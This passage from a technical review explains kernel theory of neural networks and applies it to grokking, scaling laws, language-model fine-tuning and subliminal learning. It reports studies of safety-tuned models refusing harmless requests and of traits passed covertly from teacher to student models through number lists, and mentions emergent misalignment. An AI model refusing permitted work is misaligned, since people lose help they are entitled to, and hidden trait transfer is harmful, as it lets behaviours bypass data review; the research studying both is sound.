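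Kumar and colleagues tested this by varying the output multiplier α. A larger α, which makes training lazier, lengthened the delay, and a small enough α removed it. The same happened in a network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and in a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition with AdamW. They also trained a network using eigenvectors of the initial kernel as labels. It generalized at once on the first eigenvector, grokked on the 70th and never generalized on the 100th.

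These experiments also count against earlier theories, which attributed grokking to weight decay shrinking the weights. The toy network grokked without weight decay, and its weights grew. Weight decay can still matter. *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* proves that with large initial weights and slight weight decay, training can stay near a kernel solution for a long time and then leave it abruptly. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) describes weight decay as triggering or speeding up the transition.

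Zheng, Daruwalla and colleagues (2024), in *Delays in generalization match delayed changes in representational geometry*, found that the NTK of image classifiers moved well away from its initial state before the jump in test performance. If features had stayed frozen until the jump, the kernel should have too. The jump coincided with a rapid rise in manifold capacity, a measure of how easily a linear classifier can separate the activations for different classes. When generalization was not delayed, they saw no such sharp rise.

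In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) looked for early changes in networks that learned modular addition and two other artificial tasks. They projected the last hidden layer's activations onto random subspaces and found the smallest dimension in which the classes usually remained linearly separable. This dimension falls as the features improve. Before the jump in generalization, it had already gone through 20% to 80% of its total fall on training data and 5% to 50% on test data. Meanwhile, the output layer's updates favored the training examples, and this bias faded as the network began to generalize. Chou and colleagues conclude that features improve gradually from early on, but that the output layer adapts faster and fits the training set first.

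They also dispute the MNIST example that Kumar and colleagues used, which multiplies the initial weights by more than four and trains on only 1,000 of the 60,000 images. New linear classifiers fitted to the hidden features became less accurate before the jump, so the features were getting worse. The delay disappeared with standard settings. Grokking in this case looks more like recovery from a bad start than the slow discovery of a rule.

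The strict version of the lazy-to-rich account is therefore wrong. A weaker version still holds, since features move from the first step at any finite α, and the experiments with α are good evidence that the speed of feature learning controls the delay. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say precisely how much data or training time the transition needs. In *Asymptotic Dynamics for Delayed Feature Learning in a Toy Model*, Bordelon, Kumar and colleagues later used dynamical mean-field theory to derive a formula for the gap between training and test loss, but only for the toy network. They also found that grokking in this model depends on repeated training on the same data, so this kind of gap can't open in pretraining that uses each text only once.

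### In-context learning

Language models can infer a task from a few examples in the prompt, with no change to their weights. In a simple mathematical version, each prompt contains L examples (xₗ, yₗ) and a query x₀. All the examples in a prompt obey

y = σ(u·x/√d),

where d is the number of input coordinates and σ is a fixed nonlinear function. The direction u changes from prompt to prompt, so the model has to infer it from the examples. A single attention layer without the softmax function computes

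(1/L) Σ yₗ (x₀ᵀWxₗ),

where training sets the matrix W. If W is the identity, this is the inner product of the query with the average of yₗxₗ, which points approximately along u.

*In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (Gu, Xu and Zdeborová, 2026) compares two models built around this layer. The "kernel learner" first expands each input into a fixed list of D features, which in the experiments are its linear and quadratic terms. The "feature learner" applies attention to the raw inputs, then passes the result through a learned nonlinear function. These names are loose, because the models differ mainly in where the designer puts the nonlinearity. The theory takes the input dimension, the number of training tasks and the prompt length to infinity in fixed proportions, so it also differs from a pure width limit.

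The direction u has d components, so the feature learner needs a number of examples proportional to d. Once it has estimated u, the learned function supplies all the nonlinear parts of the answer together. The kernel learner has to estimate about d²/2 quadratic coefficients separately, so it needs a number of examples proportional to d². In the experiments, the linear part of σ accounts for three quarters of the target's variance and the quadratic part for the rest. With this σ, unlimited pretraining and very large d, the formulas of Gu and colleagues give the following errors, scaled so that always answering zero has an error of 1.

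| Examples in the prompt | Feature learner | Kernel learner |
|---|---|---|
| d | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| 4d | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| 32d | 0.05 | 0.28 |

Gu and colleagues proved that the kernel learner's error stays above 0.25 until the number of examples approaches d². Their other predictions come from the replica method, a calculation from physics that is not rigorous but often accurate.

Pretraining has similar scales, because W has d² entries in the feature learner and D² in the kernel learner. With d = 32 and D = 559, these are about 1,000 and 312,000 entries. The next table gives the errors of models trained on prompts from only 24 tasks, each with 1,024 examples.

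| Pretraining prompts | Feature learner, seen tasks | Kernel learner, seen tasks | Feature learner, new tasks | Kernel learner, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36,864 | 0.061 | 0.088 | 0.421 | 0.675 |
| 1,200,000 | 0.046 | 0.037 | 0.354 | 0.657 |
| Unlimited (theory) | 0.035 | 0.023 | 0.357 | 0.671 |

With enough prompts, the kernel learner outperforms the feature learner on tasks it has seen, but it remains much worse on new ones. Increasing the number of tasks removes this advantage. The theory also predicts that a longer prompt always helps the kernel learner. It predicts that the feature learner can get worse when the prompt is longer than those in training, because its final function was fitted to the training length.

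These predictions are precise and agree with measurements over a wide range of settings. They show why the ability to learn from prompts can depend on the variety of pretraining tasks as well as the amount of data. However, the model has one attention layer, no softmax and a two-stage training procedure, and every task has the same form. A language model's pretraining text contains no labeled pool of tasks to count, so nobody can yet put the language model's values of d or task diversity into the formulas.

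### Which algorithms can an infinite transformer learn?

A model that sorts lists of 20 numbers might have learned to sort, or it might be relying on patterns that hold only for short lists. Longer lists can tell the two apart. Davidovich and Ringel (2026), in *Algorithmic Task Capture, Computational Complexity, and Inductive Bias of Infinite Transformers*, turn this idea into a definition. A transformer captures a task if, for any small error rate δ, it meets these conditions:

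- It trains on a fixed number of examples up to some size T₀.
- For a larger size T, it may train on at most C log(T/T₀) more examples, where C is a constant.
- It then answers correctly on more than a fraction 1 − δ of random problems of size T, however large T is.

If going from lists of 10 to lists of 100 takes 500 extra examples, reaching lists of 1,000 may take 1,000 extra examples in total. Davidovich and Ringel allow this small amount of retraining because attention tends to spread out over longer inputs, so even a correct procedure may need adjusting. If they allowed the number of examples to grow like a power of T, the model could relearn the task at each size.

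The bound uses the kernel limit. After training on P examples, an infinitely wide lazy transformer predicts with a weighted sum of P kernel values. Computing each kernel value requires tracking similarities between all pairs of positions through every attention layer, which takes about T³ operations for each random sample in the calculation. P grows only like log T, and the number of random samples needed grows in proportion to P, so the whole prediction takes about T³ operations times some powers of log T.

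If the infinite transformer has captured a task, this calculation is an algorithm that solves almost all random instances of the task in little more than T³ steps. So the transformer can capture only tasks for which such an algorithm exists. This excludes some tasks that the transformer could represent, since at infinite width it can in principle represent almost any function.

Davidovich and Ringel lower the bound to slightly more than T² by replacing the kernel calculation with a single pass through a large finite transformer. This version also covers the rich regime, but it assumes that a finite network approaches its limit quickly enough, even on problems much larger than those it first trained on. They note that this assumption has not been fully explored.

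In these experiments, transformers captured sorting and a copying task in which the model finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and repeats what followed it. They also captured searching for a three-token string on average, though individual runs varied. They failed to capture parsing with a context-free grammar, finding the shortest path in a graph, and finding the maximum flow through a network. Some of the models that failed on the two graph problems had 40 layers.

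The theory predicts only the parsing failure, and that prediction relies on the T² bound and its extra assumption. The bounds permit both graph problems, so something else must explain those failures. The theory can rule out some abilities but can't establish that a model will acquire any of the others. It also covers only what a fixed-depth transformer computes for its next token. A model that writes out intermediate steps can use many passes for one answer, and Davidovich and Ringel leave that case to future work.

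### Where scaling laws come from

Kernel theory gives a short derivation of power laws in the loss. It splits the target into the eigenfunctions of the infinite-width NTK, ordered by decreasing eigenvalue. Suppose the k-th eigenvalue is about k^(−a), and the components beyond the k-th contribute about k^(−ab) to the loss. Here a depends on the kernel and the data, and a small b means that much of the target lies in components the kernel learns slowly.

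After training time t, the network has learned the components whose eigenvalue times t exceeds about 1, which are the first t^(1/a). The remaining loss is then

(t^(1/a))^(−ab) = t^(−b).

Similarly, a model with p parameters can capture only about p components, which leaves a loss of about p^(−ab) when b is below 2. Both exponents follow from the spectrum of the initial kernel and the target.

In *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, Bordelon and colleagues ask when feature learning changes these exponents. They solve a two-layer linear model whose features can adapt by recombining the initial ones. If b is below 1, the kernel keeps growing during training, like t^(1−c), where c is the new exponent of the loss. The k-th component is then learned once k^(−a) × t^(2−c) reaches about 1, so the loss falls like t^(−b(2−c)). This must equal t^(−c), which gives

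c = 2b/(1 + b).

For b = 0.2, the exponent rises from 0.2 to 0.33, so halving the loss takes 8 times as much training instead of 32 times. If b is above 1, the exponent doesn't change, though feature learning can still lower the loss by a constant factor. The exponent for model size stays the same in both cases, so on hard tasks a developer should shift some of a fixed computing budget from training time to model size.

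Bordelon and colleagues tested the formula on nonlinear networks under muP. It was accurate for four-layer networks that learned functions on a circle, where the researchers could set b, and for networks trained on a million synthetic handwritten digits. On CIFAR-5M, the loss at first followed the prediction but later fell faster, especially in the richest networks. One possible reason is that the model only recombines its initial features, while a real network may create new ones. The theory also implies that architectures should rank in the same order in the lazy and rich regimes, which would let developers compare designs by their kernels. Bordelon and colleagues say this needs much more testing.

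The structure of the data can matter as much as feature learning. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (Favero, 2025) shows that infinitely wide convolutional networks can learn from high-dimensional inputs without the very large number of examples usually needed, if the target is local, meaning it depends on small patches of the input.

For language, the most successful derivation does not use a width limit. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, start from two measurements of a text collection:

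- The correlation between tokens n positions apart falls like n^(−β).
- The uncertainty about the next token, given the previous n, approaches its minimum like n^(−γ).

A correlation estimated from P tokens has a random error of about 1/√P. If correlations between tokens decay with distance n like n^(−β), a model can detect them only up to a distance of about P^(1/(2β)). If the loss above its minimum falls like n^(−γ) when the model uses n tokens of context, it falls like P^(−γ/(2β)) as the training data grows. For TinyStories, a collection of simple generated stories, β = 0.88 and γ = 0.325, which gives a predicted exponent of 0.185. For Wikipedia text, the predicted exponent is 0.141. Small transformers trained from scratch matched both predictions within the margins of error.

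The theory has no adjustable parameters, but it depends partly on training because Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ from the losses of trained models. The tests reached distances of only a few tens of tokens. The derivation assumes that a model quickly learns to use all the context within its range. Cagnetta and colleagues expect this assumption to fail for kernel methods and shallow networks, and think fixed-kernel theories offer limited guidance about language models.

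The loss may follow a power law even when the data has no power-law structure. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained transformers to predict random walks on graphs and found scaling laws even when the correlations in the data had no power-law structure. Predicting the correct power law for the loss is therefore weak evidence that a theory explains it correctly. Simon and colleagues still list predicting scaling laws among the field's open problems.

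### The task has to be known in advance

In all four cases, the theory needs a description of the task or its data before it can predict anything. Kumar and colleagues chose a target that depends on one direction, and Gu and colleagues chose the family of tasks in the prompts. Davidovich and Ringel need to know how much computation a problem requires. The scaling-law theories need a spectrum or a set of text statistics. With this information, the limits can explain why an ability appears late, why it requires varied training tasks, or why it fails on larger problems.

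A developer who wants to know whether the next model will be able to find a new kind of software flaw has no such description of the task. Even if they collected examples and measured how well the current model's kernel fits them, the theory of grokking would not predict when the ability would suddenly improve, and the theory of in-context learning would apply only if the task resembled the artificial family of tasks it covers. A forecast of the average loss would not help much either, because a rarely used ability barely affects that average.

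## Does fine-tuning a language model behave like a kernel method?

Fine-tuning continues the training of a pretrained model on a smaller dataset, for example to make it follow instructions or refuse harmful requests. Kernel theory is more likely to apply to fine-tuning than to training from scratch, because the pretrained model already has useful features and its weights usually change only a little. A linear approximation describes fine-tuning fairly well on many tasks but fails on others.

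### A kernel with learned features

The approximation keeps the first term of a Taylor series around the pretrained weights θ₀:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀).

If the model's output stays approximately linear in its weights throughout fine-tuning, the model learns by kernel regression, as in the NTK limit. But the empirical NTK here comes from the gradients of a pretrained network rather than a randomly initialized one, so it reflects what the network learned in pretraining. Two film reviews with no words in common can have similar gradients if the network has learned to recognize disappointment. A fixed kernel therefore limits the model less when the task needs only features learned in pretraining.

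Jacot and colleagues' theorem that the kernel stays constant assumes random initial weights and infinite width. It does not apply to a finite pretrained network, so researchers have to check each combination of model, task and training method.

### A test on 14 language tasks

Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, ran the first systematic test on language models. They say fine-tuning shows kernel behavior when the linear approximation predicts how the outputs change and the gradients stay roughly as they were before fine-tuning. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a 125-million-parameter model that fills in masked words, on 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per class, and compared the fine-tuned model with regression on the model's kernel from before fine-tuning.

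Most runs used a prompt that turned the task into filling in a blank. For a film review, the prompt added "It was" and a blank, and the model's probabilities for "great" and "terrible" gave the answer. Four of the tasks show the range of results:

| Accuracy with 64 examples per class, % | Fine-tuning | Kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 89.7 | 89.2 |
| Topic of news articles (AG News) | 86.8 | 85.6 |
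| Whether one sentence implies another (SNLI) | 77.3 | 65.5 |
| Type of question (TREC) | 93.2 | 77.8 |

The kernel performed comparably to fine-tuning on 12 of the 14 tasks, and eight of these also showed kernel behavior. The criteria for kernel behavior were lenient, since the linearized model had to recover only half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and the kernel's entries could change by a relative distance of up to 2, enough for an entry to triple. Malladi and colleagues chose these thresholds by hand and urge readers to look at the underlying numbers.

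With a prompt, the kernel trailed fine-tuning by only 3 percentage points on some tasks. Without one, the researchers had to add a new output layer, and the gap on those tasks grew to as much as 16 points. Malladi and colleagues explain this with a theorem that assumes pretrained networks come to solve the task perfectly from the prompt alone as width grows. The initial error then goes to zero, so the weights barely need to move and fine-tuning shows kernel behavior.

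Some of the failures fit this explanation. The prompt for TREC was just a colon, and the one for SNLI often produced ungrammatical sentences. But the pretrained model was already much better than chance on SNLI, where the kernel did badly, and close to chance on two other sentence-pair tasks where the kernel did well. So a model's initial accuracy doesn't reliably predict whether its fine-tuning will be linear.

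Malladi and colleagues also extended the theory to two common training methods, Adam and LoRA. Because Adam's early steps depend mainly on the signs of the gradients, its kernel is ∇f(x) · sign(∇f(x′)). LoRA reduces the number of trained parameters by freezing each weight matrix and adding to it the product of two thin matrices, which are trained instead. At the start of training, this amounts to a random projection of the gradients. Random projections roughly preserve inner products, so LoRA has nearly the same kernel as full fine-tuning.

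### When the kernel grows but keeps its shape

In *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the kernels of two larger models, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, while fine-tuning them with LoRA to judge the sentiment of financial text. The kernel's size changed, but the cosine similarity between the current and initial kernel tables stayed above 0.99.

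The theory still largely holds when only the kernel's size changes. If every entry of the kernel doubles, the model follows the same path at twice the speed. Wang and colleagues prove that if the kernel changes but its cosine similarity to the initial kernel stays above 1 − ε, training still follows the initial kernel once time is rescaled, with an error of at most √(2ε)/(1 − ε) times the fastest change that the initial kernel could produce. For a cosine of 0.99, this bound is about 14%.

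A single cosine can also hide changes in particular entries. Suppose two inputs each have a kernel value of 1 with themselves and 0.1 with each other. If the 0.1 falls to zero, training on one input no longer affects the other, yet the cosine between the old and new tables is 0.995. Safety questions often concern these small entries for pairs of dissimilar inputs.

Wang and colleagues used the initial kernel to choose 9,000 general training examples to add to 1,000 from a specialized field such as medicine or law. Training on the combined set raised Llama's average score by 8.7 points, compared with 0.8 points for the specialized examples alone. Adding randomly chosen general examples also helped, so only part of the gain came from using the kernel to choose them.

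### Making fine-tuning linear on purpose

Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, don't assume that fine-tuning stays close to the pretrained model. They enforce it by adding a penalty to the loss:

(λ/2) × (distance from the pretrained weights)².

Without the penalty, the paper's bound on how far the weights can move grows in proportion to the training time t. With the penalty, the bound is proportional to (1 − e^(−λt))/λ, which never exceeds 1/λ. The paper also bounds the gap between the outputs of the fine-tuned model and its linear approximation, but this second bound keeps growing with t.

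They tested the method on RoBERTa-base with LoRA. On SST-2, the results were:

| Penalty λ | Distance moved by the weights | Gap to the linear model's outputs | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.519 | 2.791 | 91.6 |
| 0.1 | 1.589 | 3.397 | 92.4 |
| 1 | 0.520 | 3.217 | 92.8 |
| 10 | 0.336 | 2.303 | 91.2 |
| 50 | 0.292 | 1.712 | 89.3 |

A strong penalty made the model more linear, and λ = 10 reduced accuracy only slightly. But with λ = 1, the weights moved only a fifth as far as they did without a penalty, and the gap was larger. Small weight changes therefore don't show that a model is linear. The proofs also assume squared loss and gradient descent, while the experiments used cross-entropy and AdamW. These results show that a developer can make fine-tuning fairly linear, but they don't show that ordinary fine-tuning is, so the paper's title is too strong.

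### One training step in three factors

The kernel is useful even when it changes during fine-tuning, because it describes how a gradient step on one example changes the model's outputs on other inputs. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) derives a formula for this effect. Let z(x) be the model's logits on input x, one for each of the V tokens in its vocabulary, let π(x) be the resulting probabilities, and let J(x) be the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights.

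Let G be the gradient of the loss on a training example u with respect to the logits. As in the earlier derivation of the NTK, a gradient step on u then changes the logits on another input o, to first order, by

Δz = −η J(o) J(u)ᵀ G = −η K G.

The log probability of token i is zᵢ minus the logarithm of Σ e^(zⱼ). Its change is therefore Δzᵢ minus the average of all the logit changes, weighted by their probabilities. Subtracting this average is the same as multiplying by A = I − 1πᵀ, where 1 is a column of ones and π is evaluated on o. The result is

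change in log π(o) ≈ −η A K G.

Each factor has a separate role:

- G is the error on the training example. For cross-entropy it equals π(u) minus the target, so it pushes the correct token up and the others down.
- K is the empirical NTK between the two inputs, a V × V table because the model has V outputs. It determines how much of the push carries over from u to o.
- A keeps the probabilities on o adding up to 1, so one token can become less likely merely because another gained.

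For a whole answer, each token is a separate prediction whose input is the prompt and the preceding tokens, and the effects add up.

The formula holds for one small step in any differentiable network, whatever its width. Predicting the effect of thousands of steps requires an assumption about K. Ren and Sutherland assume only that the relative influence of one example on the others stays fairly stable. In a classifier of handwritten digits, the size of K changed considerably during training, but the ranking of how strongly digits influenced one another changed much less. The full calculation required too much computation for language models, so they tracked a lower bound, which was also fairly stable.

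### How one answer affects others

Ren and Sutherland tested these ideas on Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They selected 5,000 examples from each of two datasets, where every example contains a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer. They fine-tuned the models on the preferred answers and tracked the probabilities of many other responses to the same prompts during training.

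Rephrased versions of the preferred answer became slightly more likely at first and then less likely. The formula accounts for both phases. Early on, the error G is large, and K spreads the increase in probability to similar answers. As the model learns the training answer, G shrinks, and the rephrased versions lose probability mainly because all probabilities must add up to 1. Random strings of words, which have little in common with the training answers, became less likely throughout.

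Preferred answers to other training questions, however, kept becoming more likely. If the training set pairs question 1 with answer 1 and question 2 with answer 2, fine-tuning also raises the probability of answer 2 after question 1. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this can make a model hallucinate by borrowing facts or phrases from an unrelated training answer. The measurements support the mechanism but are only indirect evidence that it causes hallucination. The average log probability of these misplaced answers stayed below −100, so the model would almost never produce one in full, and any practical effect would have to come from fragments.

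### Why training against a bad answer can hurt a good one

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one. Its loss is −log a, where

a = σ(β × (gain in log probability of preferred answer − gain of rejected answer)).

Gains are relative to the model before DPO, β is a constant, and σ is a function that rises from 0 to 1. The gradient pushes the preferred answer up and the rejected one down, both with strength β(1 − a), which shrinks as the model separates them.

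Researchers had noticed that long DPO training often makes both answers less likely. Ren and Sutherland trace this to what they call the squeezing effect. To isolate it, they train only the output layer and consider only the push against a rejected answer r. K is then a multiple of the identity matrix, and a step of strength s changes the logits by

Δzᵢ = s πᵢ for every other answer, and Δzᵣ = −s(1 − πᵣ).

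The logit of every answer other than r rises in proportion to that answer's probability, so the most likely among these gains most. To first order, an answer j other than r becomes more likely only if πⱼ > Σₖ πₖ² − πᵣ, where the sum runs over all answers, including r.

Consider a choice among four answers, with s = 1:

| Answer | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A | After pushing down D and pulling up B |
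|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.700 | 0.803 | 0.595 | 0.523 |
| B | 0.200 | 0.139 | 0.280 | 0.407 |
| C | 0.090 | 0.056 | 0.113 | 0.067 |
| D | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.012 | 0.003 |

When the step pushes down the unlikely answer D, the threshold is 0.538 − 0.010 = 0.528, which only A exceeds. D started with little probability, so most of A's gain comes from B and C. Training against D therefore makes B less likely, even if B is the answer people prefer. Pushing down A, the likely answer, instead makes all the others more likely.

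The last column shows a limit of the argument. When DPO compares two single-token answers to the same prompt, the terms that cause squeezing cancel, and B rises as intended. Longer answers soon diverge, and from then on their tokens follow different text, so the terms cancel only partly. Ren and Sutherland leave a full analysis of longer answers to future work.

The experiments show the predicted pattern. During eight passes of DPO, all the tracked types of response eventually became less likely. But the log probability of the model's most likely token, summed over the positions of the preferred answer, rose from −113 to −63. These tokens need not form a good answer, and the growing concentration of probability may explain why models sometimes repeat phrases after DPO.

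Counterintuitively, the theory also suggests fixing this by training the model on the rejected answers first, so that DPO does not lower the probability of answers that are already unlikely. Ren and Sutherland tried this with Qwen1.5-1.8B. The altered model was slightly worse than the standard one before DPO, but after four passes of DPO its answers were preferred by ChatGPT in 69% of comparisons and by Claude in 60%. This result is better evidence than the probability curves because it comes from testing an intervention. However, the altered model had also trained on twice as many answers, which may have helped in other ways.

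Later methods weaken the harmful push directly. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reduces the weight of a rejected answer when the model already assigns it a low probability. A vision-language model trained with the paper's two-stage method scored 89.6 on the MMBench benchmark, compared with 84.9 after ordinary DPO. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes squeezing to errors that grow rapidly along directions where the loss curves strongly, and proposes an optimizer that penalizes this curvature.

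### Refusals and reinforcement learning

The same formula helps explain why safety training can make a model refuse harmless requests. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. The two larger models then resisted over 90% of harmful prompts, but all three refused more than 20% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, such as one asking how to kill a Python process.

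Lu and colleagues measured the size of K between prompts, using the first token of the response. It stayed large throughout training between harmful prompts and harmless but alarming ones, so a step that taught refusal on the first group also affected the second. The measure has no sign, so it can't show whether that effect raised or lowered refusal, and it came from only 75 prompts, but the two groups' refusal rates did rise together. They then added an earlier training stage that pushes the two groups' internal activations apart. They report that this reduces unnecessary refusals while preserving safety.

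Reinforcement learning is harder to analyze because the model generates its own training answers, which change as it learns. Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, splits the kernel into two parts. If φ(x) is the last hidden layer's activation vector, then

K = (φ(x) · φ(x′)) I + a part from training the layers below.

Rewarding a token in one context raises its logit in every context where the inner product is positive. In two language models, the average cosine similarity between activation vectors was above 0.6, so the first part of the kernel distinguishes poorly between contexts. The model mostly samples tokens it already favors, and rewarding them makes its outputs more concentrated. Tomihari suggests this is one reason reinforcement learning reduces the variety of a model's answers. The second part of the kernel can counteract the effect, so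 the argument shows a tendency but not how much variety is lost. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) extends the three-factor formula to GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, and again finds that lowering the probability of unwanted answers requires care.

### Where the approximation breaks

The simplest problem is that a step can be too large for the first-order formula. For the push against D in the table, the formula gives probabilities of 0.831, 0.144, 0.058 and 0.002, which add up to 1.036. With a step one tenth as large, the total is 1.0004. In practice, the best learning rate can be too large for linear theory. On AG News, the kernel classified articles almost as well as fine-tuning did, yet fine-tuning with Adam did not show kernel behavior. Malladi and colleagues suggest that a very small learning rate would have sufficed, but that the best-performing runs used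 larger ones.

The growing bound of Rahimi Afzal and colleagues suggests that errors also build up over long training. Adam is also harder to describe with a kernel because its updates come to depend on the whole history of gradients. Malladi and colleagues cite a proof that no kernel describes the later stages of Adam training with large batches. Ren and Sutherland's weaker assumption is more realistic for long runs, but it usually predicts only which answers will become more or less likely, not by how much.

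A fixed kernel fails most clearly when the task requires distinguishing inputs whose gradients in the pretrained model are nearly the same. If a harmful prompt and a harmless one have nearly the same similarities to every fine-tuning example, kernel regression must change the model's outputs on them in nearly the same way. Lu and colleagues avoided this problem by changing the features, and therefore the kernel, before safety training began. Researchers could have used the original model's kernel to anticipate the unnecessary refusals, but not to predict how well this change would work.

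## Can the kernel picture explain traits that spread or generalize unexpectedly?

The refusal experiments used harmful and harmless prompts that looked alike, so it was not surprising that training on one group affected the other. In two other effects, fine-tuning changes a model's answers to questions that seem unrelated to the training data. In subliminal learning, a model picks up another model's traits from text that doesn't mention them. In emergent misalignment, training on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model misbehave more generally. The kernel picture explains much of subliminal learning in small networks and part of it in language models, but it has contributed little to explaining emergent misalignment.

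### A preference passed on through numbers

Alex Cloud and coworkers described subliminal learning in 2025 and published their study in *Nature* in 2026. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment. Researchers give a language model, the teacher, a hidden instruction saying that it loves owls. The teacher then continues lists of numbers, and the researchers discard replies that contain anything but numbers. They train a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining lists without the instruction. When asked for its favorite animal, the student often names the owl.

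The effect can be very large. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) used a teacher instructed to love cats and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with about seven billion parameters. The original model named the cat in 3.1% of its answers, while a student trained on the teacher's lists did so in 91.1%. A control student, trained on lists from a teacher without the instruction, named it in 2.9%. Abilities can spread too. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student trained on a teacher's unrelated outputs counted letters with 59.8% accuracy, compared with 27.3% for the original model.

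Cloud's team found that number lists passed on a trait only if teacher and student came from the same base model. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) later found weaker transfer between different models. They used versions of Pythia with 160 million parameters. They counted a run as clear transfer if the student gave the target animal a higher probability than any control student did.

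| What teacher and student share | Runs with clear transfer | Median gain in those runs, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| The whole pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Initial weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order, but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

Sharing the pretrained model therefore matters a great deal, but it is not necessary. In a second model family, OLMo, sharing only the initial weights gave no larger gain than sharing neither the initial weights nor the pretraining text.

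### What one training step guarantees

Cloud's team also proved a theorem about the student's first step. Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Through Noise*, give a short version based on the linear approximation. Suppose that teacher and student start from the same weights and that the teacher's training changes them by a small amount Δ_T. Let J be the matrix of derivatives, with respect to the weights, of the outputs that the student will imitate. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ_T, and one gradient step on the squared difference changes the student's weights by

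Δ_S = η JᵀJ Δ_T, so Δ_S · Δ_T = η |JΔ_T|² ≥ 0.

The student moves toward the teacher or at right angles to it, whatever inputs the researchers choose. If the teacher took one small gradient step on some loss, then to first order the student's step cannot raise that loss.

The theorem requires identical starting weights, a small change in the teacher and one small step of plain gradient descent. It gives no minimum size for the effect and does not cover later steps.

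*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) examines those later steps in a small network that Cloud's team devised. The network classifies handwritten digits and has ten class outputs, one per digit, and three auxiliary outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher is trained to classify digits using only the class outputs, but its auxiliary outputs also change because they share the hidden layers. The student starts from the teacher's initial weights and learns to match the teacher's auxiliary outputs on images of random noise. Although its training included no digit images, the student classified digits with 55% accuracy on average over 100 seeds, compared with 10% for guessing.

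The gradient for matching the auxiliary outputs was almost perpendicular to the gradient for classifying digits, with an average cosine of 0.0075, but the overlap was positive on 78% of steps. When Kitkana and Arora removed the overlapping part from each step, accuracy fell to 10%, while the student matched the auxiliary outputs as well as before. The intervention cancels first-order progress on digits by design, so the drop in accuracy shows only that higher-order effects did not make up for the loss.

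### A kernel between different outputs

Li and colleagues explain the digit experiment with the same one-step formula that Ren and Sutherland applied to fine-tuning. Let z(x) be the class outputs on a digit image x, and h(u) the m auxiliary outputs on a noise image u. A student's step on u changes its class outputs on x by

Δz(x) = −η M (h_student(u) − h_teacher(u)).

Each entry of M is the inner product of the gradient of a class output on x and the gradient of an auxiliary output on u. Li and colleagues call M a cross-task kernel. Unlike the usual NTK, it connects two different sets of outputs.

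Now suppose the teacher took a single step on x, where its error was G. By the same reasoning, this changed its auxiliary outputs on u by −η_T MᵀG, where η_T is the teacher's learning rate. The transpose appears because the influence now runs from class outputs to auxiliary ones. The student starts from the same weights, so its first step is

Δz(x) = −η η_T M Mᵀ G.

The teacher's task calls for moving the outputs in the direction −G. The inner product of Δz(x) with −G is ηη_T |MᵀG|², which is never negative.

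In an example with two classes and one auxiliary output, M = (0.2, −0.1) and G = (−0.5, 0.5), so the first class is correct. Leaving out the learning rates, the teacher's step raises its auxiliary output by 0.15. When the student copies this rise, its class outputs change by 0.15 × (0.2, −0.1) = (0.03, −0.015), which favors the correct class. If M had the opposite sign, the teacher's auxiliary output would fall by 0.15, but the student's class outputs would change by the same amounts as before, because both the teacher's step and the student's step multiply by M and the two sign changes cancel.

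Real teachers train on many images for many steps. For this case, Li and colleagues split the student's change into an M Mᵀ term, a term for the drift of the weights, and a term for the teacher's other training images. They argue that the M Mᵀ term accumulates while the other two average out. They don't prove this, but the assumption fits the weak but persistent overlap that Kitkana and Arora measured.

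### Shared starts, auxiliary outputs and noise

The account makes three predictions, which Li and colleagues tested with a network of 100 hidden neurons. The first is that transfer requires a shared start and passes through the hidden layer:

| Student | Digit accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| Same initial weights as the teacher | 75.16 |
| Same initial weights, output layers frozen | 73.11 |
| Same initial weights, hidden layer frozen | 8.37 |
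| Different initial weights | 9.52 |
| No training | 8.37 |

In the fourth row, the students' hidden and output layers both differed from the teacher's, so the row does not show which weights must match. Brockers and colleagues tested this by randomizing only the student's hidden layers. With 500 auxiliary outputs, a million noise images per pass and some output layers frozen, the student reached 96.82% accuracy, nearly the same as the teacher's 96.86%. When they instead randomized the student's class output layer, accuracy stayed at chance.

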